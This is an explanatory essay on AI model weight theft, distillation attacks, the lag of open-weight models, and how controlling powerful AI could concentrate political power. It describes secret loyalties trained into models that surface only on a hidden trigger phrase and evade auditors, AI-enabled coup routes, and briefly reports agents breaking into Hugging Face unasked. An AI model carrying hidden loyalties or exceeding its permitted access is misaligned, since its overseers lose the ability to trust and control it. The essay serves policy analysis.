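A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model. Copying them is quick. A model with 1.05 trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 8.4 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second would copy it in 2 hours and 20 minutes.

Before each of the two best-known leaks, the developer had given copies of its model to outsiders and relied on them to keep the copies private, so nobody needed to break into its servers. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and within days a programmer had published software that could run the smaller versions of the model on a laptop. In January 2024, an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a model that Mistral had shared with the customer.

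Hosted models avoid this weakness, but their weights can still be stolen. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways to steal weights, including bribing employees, exploiting software flaws and getting physical access to the machines. They defined five levels of security, from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the most capable states even when those states make the theft a top priority. They recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, giving fewer employees access to them, and paying outsiders to attempt a theft. They thought stopping the most capable states would take much more investment over several years.

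Some of this advice conflicts with wide use of a model. A server needs the weights to answer requests, so a developer with hundreds of millions of users needs copies on many servers, some of which belong to cloud companies.

A developer can also limit how quickly data leaves those servers, and Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it would do so. At 10 megabits per second, copying the same file would take almost ten days, which gives security staff more time to notice. The limit would hardly affect ordinary users, because text takes up so little space. A 1,000-word answer is about 6,000 bytes, so the weights are as large as 175 million such answers.

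A copy is of little use without suitable hardware. To produce each small piece of text, the computer has to read the weights it will use, so they need to be in fast memory close to the processor. A fast disk can read about 7 billion bytes per second. At that speed, a model that used all its weights for every piece of text would take 150 seconds to read them each time, and over twelve hours to write a reply of 300 pieces. Many large models use only some of their weights at each step, which makes them faster, but they would still run very slowly on a home computer.

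Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* lists 288 gigabytes of memory for the Rubin R200, one of Nvidia's newest chips, and 144 gigabytes for Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT. Just holding this model in memory would therefore take at least four of the Nvidia chips or eight of Huawei's. A criminal gang could afford that, but a company serving millions of people from stolen weights would need thousands of chips.

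Lacking hardware is a bigger obstacle for someone who steals a model's weights than for someone who wants to use published ones. Commercial hosts run open models for anyone who pays. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack on a company network would cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. A reputable host would probably refuse to run stolen weights, so the thief would have to find chips to run them on.

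### Distillation

A rival can copy part of a model's ability without having its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many requests, collects its answers and trains a weaker model to produce similar ones. Learning from these answers is much easier than discovering good ones by trial and error. Developers routinely distil their own large models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

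In March 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. The project cost under $600, and in an informal comparison Alpaca followed instructions about as well as OpenAI's model. But later that year, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al.) found that such imitations had learned the original's style much better than its knowledge or skill. A model can learn how an assistant talks from relatively few examples, but it needs far more to learn to reason or write complex software.

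In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, it counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A busy programmer could send as many as the average account did, roughly 670, which helps explain why a developer has to look for patterns across accounts. OpenAI and Google have also complained that distillation lets rivals copy advanced abilities more quickly and cheaply, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

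By October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new defences had cut the data distillers collected by about 90% to 99%. The company mainly protects the text in which Claude works through a problem before it answers, which distillers value most because it shows a weaker model each step of the reasoning as well as the result. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic limits how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a two-stage classifier to block attempts to extract it, and bans persistent offenders or charges them for blocked requests.

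The reduction is Anthropic's own early estimate, which cannot include distillers the company fails to detect. Even a large reduction may leave a useful amount of data. The estimated reduction would have left between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the 16 million exchanges reported in February. That is at least three times what the Stanford researchers used, though probably much less than a company needs to copy advanced reasoning.

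These defences seem to have little effect on ordinary customers. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-positive rate below 0.1%, but the company has given up significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. Hiding a model's reasoning also makes it harder for customers to find out why an answer is wrong.

Output control also limits distillation, because a rival cannot train on answers that the model refuses to give. But training on harmless answers may also make the rival's model better at the refused tasks. Zhipu called its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model's skill at cyberattacks came partly from its skill at programming. A rival that buys programming help from a developer's model could therefore use the answers to train a model that is better at hacking.

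### Independent development and falling costs

Rivals can also learn to build capable models themselves. Zhipu attributes all of GLM-5.3's gains to further post-training of the base model behind GLM-5.2, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains the result simply: Zhipu is very good at this work and has been developing the same line of models since 2021. Anthropic, however, says Zhipu tried to distil Claude's abilities while developing GLM-5.3. Both skill and distillation may have contributed, but nobody outside Zhipu can say how much of the improvement came from each.

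Independent development gets easier as researchers find ways to train equally good models with less computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2023 with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, less than a sixth as many, and scored higher on Epoch's index of ability. This implies that the computing needed to match GPT-4 halved roughly every eight months or faster.

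In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues found the same rate using a much larger collection of models, but their 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months. If the computing needed halved every 8 months, a training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $4.4 million in three years, even if chips became no cheaper. It would cost about $700,000 if the halving took 5 months and $17 million if it took 14.

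An average rate of efficiency gains may also mislead, because not all developers benefit equally. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithmic efficiency had improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They found that improvements that help at every scale could account for a factor of less than 100. Most of the remainder came from changes that save more computing in larger training runs. A small developer would then gain much less than the average.

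Yet followers have sometimes caught up much faster than even the fastest of these rates would allow. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing behind GPT-5, and it scored within two index points of GPT-5 less than six months later. If the computing needed halves every eight months, an elevenfold saving should take over two years. Epoch calls its GPT-5 figure speculative, but the figure would have to be very wrong to remove the discrepancy. Distillation and ideas that researchers publish or take to new employers may each explain part of it.

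The main defence against independent development is to limit access to chips. Chinese companies rented American-designed chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia until the US government tightened its rules. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Zhipu delayed its releases as a result. But such limits also encourage excluded companies to find substitutes, and DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips.

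### How far open-weight models lag behind

The open-weight lag is the time between a capability first appearing in a closed model and first appearing in an open-weight one. Researchers usually estimate it from test scores. Epoch AI estimated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. It took that day's best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months.

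"Not significantly better" is a standard generous to open models. Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the best estimate of the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

The difference between the two lag estimates matters when we convert time into ability. The leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year on Epoch's index, so a four-month lag should correspond to a gap of about 5 points. But Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. The stricter standard gives a lag of six months, which corresponds to 7 points, so the generous standard probably explains most of the mismatch. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5,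 which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

AISI measured the lag in cybersecurity alone. On 70 short tasks that test particular skills, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested it on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this result weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks. In 2025, AISI's internal tests found a lag of six to ten months.

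Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer estimate from Epoch's cybersecurity index. Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) averages the lag over 18 tests, while Raschka uses a single index that combines several tests.

| Estimate | What the tests cover | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter standard |
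| Dborin | Average of 18 tests | June 2026 | Just under 5 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General ability | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |

These estimates don't show a clear trend. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so by its measure the lag has grown slightly. On one popular index, Dborin found that the lag had been shrinking since 2024 and would disappear around 3 December 2026 if the trend continued. He distrusted this result because the average over all 18 tests had barely changed. On 3 December, Raschka published a calculation that found a lag of 93 days, though he used a different index.

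Even for a single open model, the lag behind closed models depends heavily on the test. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that more than a year passed before an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, matched GPT-4 on a set of programming tasks. On Raschka's index, the same model was only 71 days behind the closed model that first reached its score.

The lag also grows each day until a better open model is released. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the company published its weights on 4 November. A month later it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had appeared.

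Most of these figures probably understate how far behind open models are. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public tests. Raschka also compares only models that the public could use, while leading companies keep some of their best models private. If Mythos Preview was already as capable as Fable 5 in April, Ergo took almost eight months to catch up, not six.

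The lag can be longer in the field that a developer restricts. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in general ability when it came out. But The Decoder reports that British and American officials found it far behind the leading American models on a test using 41 flaws from the Chrome browser, and unable to complete the hardest stages.

### Whether the frontier stays central

People who expect powerful AI to stay in few hands cite the cost of building it, as Barak does in *All Watched Over*. He adds that the United States is falling behind on open weights while closed models face growing restrictions.

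Some companies known for open models have also begun to keep their best models closed. Meta, which published the Llama models, released Muse Spark in April 2026 only as a hosted model. Alibaba has done the same with its largest Qwen 4 model. If the companies behind the best open models did this more often, the open-weight lag could lengthen even if just as many companies could still build a frontier model. More people would depend on hosted models, but they could choose among several developers.

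The shortage of chips and the new defences against distillation may have a similar effect. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that together they could leave Chinese models nine months behind. In November it reported that the leading American model scored 65 on a widely used index and the leading Chinese model 47. The index had recently changed its tests in a way that lowered Chinese models' relative scores, so part of this gap comes from the new tests. A few weeks later, the American company Amazon published Ergo's weights, so open models don't depend entirely on Chinese developers.

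On the opposing view, having the best model hardly matters, because a restriction covers a particular capability that will soon be available elsewhere. If open models are always six months behind, blocking a dangerous use today only blocks it for six months. After that, attackers can do what the restriction was meant to prevent, even though the developer's next model will be better still.

Both views can be right because they concern different things. A few developers may always have the best model, just as large organisations kept the most powerful computers after people had computers at home. This gives them an advantage wherever being ahead of others matters, such as in research or in defending a network against an enemy with an older model. But it doesn't let them control a capability that only requires a model to reach a fixed level. A model that can shut down a poorly defended hospital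 remains dangerous after better models appear, unless the hospital improves its defences.

Restrictions may also drive users to less restricted models. This was not a serious threat while open models were much worse. DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025, but Cloutier, Kan and colleagues claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used it for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do much of the programming and other work that made Anthropic rich. Open models are often cheaper too. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2.

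So far, though, restrictions have not driven away most customers. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, after the company released Fable 5 with unusually broad safeguards. Most customers rarely encounter the safeguards, so they have little reason to switch to a weaker model to avoid them. Security researchers whose work Fable blocks every day have a much stronger reason to leave.

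Attackers have the most reason to switch models, since they can choose whichever one refuses least. A developer may therefore keep nearly all its honest customers and still prevent little harm. But if the restriction forces attackers to use an older model, they get worse help.

### Buying time

Pilz, Heim and Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a temporary restriction can be worthwhile if people use the time to prepare. When training becomes more efficient, more people can afford any given capability, but the largest developers can also use the savings to build something better, so they will usually discover a dangerous capability first. Pilz and colleagues propose that these developers use their lead to warn others and build defences before the capability spreads.

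Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this period an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), she argues that trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive control as the capability became cheaper. She thinks it would be better to treat the spread as inevitable and prepare for it.

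Project Glasswing was an attempt to do this, and Fasano and colleagues describe it as a head start for defenders. The head start was shorter than Anthropic had expected. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 about four months after Mythos Preview, and ten weeks after Anthropic predicted that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 was well behind the best closed models, but it need not be as good as Mythos Preview to be dangerous. According to Fasano and colleagues, it too could build complete attacks on its own.

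Whether defenders have enough time before a capability spreads depends on how quickly they can finish their work. Suppose they need one month to find the flaws in a medical records system and two months to repair them, and hospitals need another six to install the repairs. If an equally capable open model appears after five months, attackers have four months to exploit the flaws in hospitals that haven't installed the repairs. This danger would be removed if the developer delayed the spread by four more months, or if the hospitals installed the repairs in two months instead of six.

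The second solution may be more realistic, because installation is slow for reasons that have little to do with AI. A hospital can't restart its machines at any time, and someone has to check that the repair doesn't break anything else. Papadatos, a critic of open release quoted by The Next Web, points out that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, thinks open models make up for this, since a system that stops one attack can help defend against millions of others. But each organisation still has to install that system.

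Repairs can even help attackers, because anyone can compare a repair's published code with the old version and work out what was wrong. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which GLM-5.3 did this with repairs to the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Defenders therefore gain less from finding thousands of flaws if users receive the repairs weeks after the code becomes public. Software makers could close this gap without any restriction on AI by sending out each repair as soon as its code is public.

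Defenders also have to start early. A bank that received Mythos Preview in April had about four months before GLM-5.3, and a company that joined on 2 June had about ten weeks. Tiered access gives defenders useful time only if it reaches the people who must make the repairs, and small organisations often depend on suppliers that were not among the first partners.

In biology, a few months would achieve much less. Software companies can repair millions of computers overnight, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly. Governments could stockpile protective equipment or require companies that make DNA to check what customers order, but building factories and passing laws usually take years, so a six-month open-weight lag would be far too short. Developers therefore have a stronger reason to keep knowledge that could help someone engineer a disease out of open models entirely, and governments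 have a stronger reason to start preparing before any model has that capability.

If no good defence exists, a restriction can only postpone the harm. The delay may still be valuable, because every year without a catastrophe is a benefit in itself and someone may invent a defence in the meantime. But delay alone is a much weaker justification for a burdensome restriction than a plan that will make the restriction unnecessary.

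A developer that restricts a model to gain time should loosen the restriction once that time has run out. Individual security researchers could not apply for access to Mythos until 6 October, weeks after GLM-5.3 had become available to anyone, including criminals. Anthropic could still justify withholding whatever Mythos did better than GLM-5.3. But for attacks that were already possible with GLM-5.3, the delay kept a better tool from honest researchers and did little to stop criminals.

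## What lasting control would mean for political power

Open-weight models have so far matched the best closed models within months, so no developer has kept a capability to itself for long. If a company or government kept a much stronger model to itself, it could escape the dictator's dilemma, because it could collect the benefits without letting anyone else use the model freely. Some researchers fear that it could also escape an older limit on rulers, their dependence on other people.

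Their argument has three premises:

1. Rulers have tolerated some freedom because they needed productive and informed people to run the economy, and willing people to carry out orders.
2. A capable enough AI that obeys its controller could supply the labour, information and enforcement instead.
3. A small group could keep that AI under its own control.

If all three are true, a future ruler would lose less by repressing people, and they would have fewer ways to stop him.

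### Why rulers have needed other people

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the whole population. A government that jails too many of its workers loses the goods they make and the taxes they pay, and the remaining workers can strike. The episode notes for 80,000 Hours' *how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* similarly claim that democracies could flourish after the Industrial Revolution because nations needed educated and informed citizens to use new technology and stay competitive.

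The need for skilled workers doesn't guarantee democracy, since China has educated hundreds of millions of people under one-party rule. That need gives people some bargaining power, which may bring them better wages or services without the vote. Rulers of oil-rich autocracies need workers less, and Egorov and his co-authors found that they repress the media more. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. If income from AI works like income from oil, it may be most dangerous where institutions are already weak.

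Amodei also argues that autocrats need humans to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane most humans will be. In December 1989 the Romanian army turned against Ceaușescu, who fled his capital. In the spring of that year, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square. He went to prison, and other commanders carried out the order. Refusal therefore limits a ruler only when more people refuse than he can replace in time.

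### What an obedient AI could replace

Amodei describes a future system that he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He imagines armed drones that follow every citizen, and surveillance used to list everyone who disagrees with the government, even people who have never said so. A personal assistant might spend years shaping its user's opinions, and another system might advise the ruler on strategy.

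He offers no experiment showing that AI could reliably detect hidden disagreement. Yang's work on censorship suggests this could be difficult, because frightened people produce poor data. An AI that listened to private conversations would have better evidence than a censor reading public posts, but people who knew it was listening would presumably become more careful at home too.

Software alone could not replace the workers who harvest crops and repair pipes. Amodei expects AI to speed up the development of robots for such work. Until those robots exist, a ruler who had automated half the economy would still depend on the people working in the other half, and a strike by electricians could shut down the automated half too.

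Seizing power might require much less automation than running an economy. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways to seize power with AI in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone inside a developer could train a secret loyalty into a model that the army later adopts. Or a small group could have sole access to a model far better than any other at hacking, weapons design or planning, and use it against everyone else.

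All three reduce the number of human accomplices a plot requires. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each member had an independent 2% chance of exposing the plot, a plot with 500 members would have about a 0.004% chance of staying secret. With 50 members the chance would be 36%, and with 5 it would be 90%.

Copies of one AI model tend to behave alike, so AI accomplices in a coup would not act independently, as soldiers can. If the model would refuse to help, the plotters might lose their whole workforce at once, but if it would obey, no copy would refuse. The training of a few models could then matter as much as the consciences of thousands of soldiers, and whoever can retrain a model may be able to stop it from refusing.

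The second premise also depends on the AI obeying its controller. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although nobody had asked them to, so developers cannot yet count on obedience. A dictator who replaced his army with such agents might lose power to them, and his subjects would not necessarily be better off.

### How long such a regime could last

Dictatorships can change when dictators die, their successors quarrel, or officials gradually reinterpret what the founder wanted. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AI able to do everything humans can do would remove these sources of change.

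A regime could store a detailed description of its aims in many places and compare the copies, so that damage to one would do no lasting harm. Because a written description leaves room for interpretation, the regime could also store an AI system that understood the aims and have a fresh copy judge each new case. Other AI systems could check that the ones running the state had not drifted from those aims. Finnveden and his co-authors conclude that such institutions could pursue fixed aims for at least millions of years.

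This claim describes what would be technically possible and is not a forecast. Permanent control would require AI that reliably pursues the aims it is given and a regime so dominant that no outsider could overthrow it. The rulers would also have to want permanence, and many might prefer to stay free to change their minds. Even much weaker lock-in would be serious. If a regime kept control after its founder died, its subjects would lose one of their most dependable chances for change.

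### From controlling answers to controlling people

Restricting a model's answers does not give its developer control over the people who use it. Chinese models often refuse to help organise a petition, but a citizen can still write one by hand and take it to the neighbours.

Output control brings more power when the model carries out actions. If protest organizers relied on AI agents to book halls, send invitations and pay printers, refusals would obstruct them at every step. If government offices and weapons also ran on the model, its controller could decide what they did. The political power gained from controlling a model therefore depends on how much of a society's work passes through it, and especially on whether people can still do that work another way.

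A controller could also influence people without refusing them anything. Amodei warns that AI companies, including his own, could use their products to "brainwash" their customers. Journalists could spot the change in Grok's tone because Grok posted in public, but they would find it much harder to notice a slight bias in millions of private conversations, especially if the bias differed from user to user.

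### Whether rival developers restore a balance

In *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) compares a single dominant AI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings* that gives its owner power over everyone else. He thinks that several competing projects, or "Three Rings", would be considerably safer. Each would have to sell its services at competitive prices, which would make its customers more capable and so harder to exploit. The customers could demand strong evidence that the AI systems were not secretly loyal to their developers. If one project behaved badly, the others could punish it, though he admits that a few projects might instead collude.

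Amodei doubts that such a balance would last. Each generation of AI can help build the next, so the leader might keep getting further ahead. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he suggests that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines. So far, there is little sign from the open-weight lag that the leaders are pulling away, but the lag could grow if AI takes over more of the research.

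Even a stable balance of power between states might not protect their citizens. Amodei describes a world of several autocratic powers, each with its own powerful AI. None could conquer the others, but each could repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with. Competition between companies could help those people only if their government allowed them to use a foreign or independent model.

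Competition can also weaken a developer's restrictions, because a customer who finds them too strict can buy from another developer. That customer could be a government that wants fewer limits on surveillance or a citizen who wants franker answers.

### The developer or the state

In February 2026 the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the department's classified networks. It said the agreement contained protections on the same two subjects.

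Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while it considered the case. The two rulings left Anthropic free to work with other agencies but shut out of defence contracts as the litigation continued.

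The department had a serious argument that a supplier that vetoes lawful military decisions exercises a power nobody gave it, because voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. But AI can change what a lawful power allows. Amodei thinks it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record conversations in public places on a massive scale. Until recently nobody could have sorted through so many recordings. An AI could use them to map the loyalties of most citizens, and the government would have gained this ability without any vote in Congress.

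The dispute suggests that a developer in a democracy can refuse a government and survive, but cannot stop it from turning to a competitor. Anthropic could also appeal to independent courts, which a Chinese company would not have. When the same government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 in June, Anthropic disagreed but complied the same day. A state willing to use its full powers therefore usually prevails. But it still needs a developer's engineers to build and run the models, so some of the state's old dependence on willing people remains inside the AI companies.

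Amodei ranks the groups he fears might abuse AI to hold or seize power. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, followed by democracies with advanced AI, then undemocratic countries that could seize large data centres on their territory, and finally AI companies, because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei competes with Chinese developers and wants to deny them chips, so he is not a neutral judge. But by June he was also writing that AI would soon be too capable to "be fully entrusted to either governments or companies".

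On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Auditors and board committees may restrain a reckless executive but are poorly placed to stop a government that wants to use a model against its own citizens.

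### Whether to spread the power or concentrate it

Barak writes in *All Watched Over* that no party should have a monopoly on intelligence, including the AI itself. He credits the survival of American democracy to checks and balances, since not all its presidents have been saints or geniuses. He also warns that governments have long cited threats to justify taking away people's freedom, and that some of those threats were real. There were Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, and the National Security Agency was pursuing real terrorists when Edward Snowden exposed its methods. Barak thinks the loss of liberty was not worth it in either case.

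This is a strong argument against concentrating power temporarily, until the danger has passed. The people holding power would decide when the danger was over, and by then it might be impossible to overrule them. Barak compares this to revolutions that promise freedom and end in dictatorship. He still wants developers to invest in safeguards, as long as they test whether the risks are real and whether the safeguards work.

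Cotton-Barratt explains how sole control might corrupt even people with good intentions. Most people behave well partly because others reward them when they do and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer faces this pressure, and hears less criticism because others are afraid to voice it, much as in Wintrobe's dilemma. The position also attracts people who want power for its own sake. Even a kind holder would have a reason to put off sharing power, because keeping it leaves every option open. Everyone else would live at the holder's mercy, which Cotton-Barratt considers bad in itself, just as slavery is bad even under a benevolent master.

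He says that his essay is deliberately one-sided, and that a single project might still be the best option available. Some people who favour concentration also dispute the psychology, arguing that past rulers were cruel mainly because they feared rivals and wanted other people's wealth. A ruler with nothing to fear and more than enough of everything would lose little by being generous, and an honest AI adviser would spare him the flattery that misled earlier dictators. Nobody has observed such a ruler, so this is speculation. It also offers no reassurance if the ruler is one of the few people who enjoy cruelty, because nobody could remove him.

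The best argument for concentrating control of powerful AI models is that wider access could help people make weapons of mass destruction. Mass killing requires both motive and ability, and Amodei points out that the two seldom coincide. A person able to make a plague is usually a trained biologist with a promising career and no wish to kill millions. A model that guided any angry person through the process would give that ability to people who do want to kill.

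A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why widespread access could be so dangerous. Suppose that a million people can build such a weapon, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 63% a year. If only ten governments can build it and each has a 0.1% chance of using it, the combined chance is about 1%. A threat of retaliation may restrain ten governments, but it won't deter someone who is anonymous or ready to die. Since nobody can recall published weights, somebody would have to prevent others from building or releasing such models, and might need stronger AI to do it.

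The same arithmetic is also an argument against having a single controller. If the only one who controls a powerful AI has a 1% chance each year of becoming a tyrant, the chance over fifty years is about 39%, and the tyranny might be permanent. Which danger is greater depends on how destructive the capability is and whether cheap defences exist, so a policy that suits programming skill could be disastrous for virology.

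The two sides can agree about some capabilities. A developer can refuse nearly everyone help with designing viruses and still let citizens use a strong model to study a law, question an official or organise a union. Governments can also make weapons harder to build without controlling AI. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. Mandatory screening of DNA orders would reduce the danger, though he thinks it should add to safeguards on models, not replace them. He also acknowledges that an overreaction to AI-assisted terrorism could produce a surveillance state.

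### Checks on whoever holds the model

One proposal is to share authority over the weights, so that no individual can use or retrain the strongest model alone. A developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among five people, any three of whom could reconstruct it. The key is the height at zero of a quadratic curve, and each person receives a different point on that curve. Three points determine the curve, but infinitely many quadratic curves pass through any two. Two corrupt keyholders therefore could not unlock the weights by themselves, and if two refused to cooperate, the other three still could.

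The mathematics does not protect weights in use, because a running model needs them unlocked. An engineer who controls the server might copy or alter them without asking the keyholders. The arrangement also fails if one person can appoint or dismiss all five keyholders. Cotton-Barratt singles out this weakness when he recommends that nobody gain too much control over who else has power.

Developers could also publish rules for how their models behave. Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train their systems to refuse to help with coups and have outsiders audit them for secret loyalties. Such rules would restore some of the protection once provided by soldiers who refused orders, and they could apply to a company's own executives as well as its customers. But publishing a rule does not prove that the model follows it. A hidden loyalty might show only in response to a secret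 phrase that no auditor thinks to try. A developer may also keep a version without safeguards for its own use or supply a different one to the army, and plotters would want one of those rather than the public version.

Amodei proposes several legal limits on governments. Courts or a review panel could have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, and a law would ban governments from using fully autonomous weapons at home. Another law would stop agencies from buying citizens' data from private companies for mass analysis. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have the right to an AI at least as capable as the one the government was using against them. This right could greatly help an ordinary defendant, but only if the government admitted which system it had used. The off switch would work only if someone were willing to use it when the president objected.

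For companies, Amodei recommends outside testing of the strongest models and a government power to block dangerous releases. A government could use that power to punish developers who disobey it, so he would limit it to four kinds of risk, such as biological weapons, and add protection against political favouritism. He also wants companies to divide power internally, through bodies such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is independent and meant to hold the company to its mission. Such a body may overrule an ambitious chief executive, but it has no power over a government. If a government threatened to ruin the company unless it removed a restriction, the trustees would depend on judges, legislators and competitors to make refusal possible.
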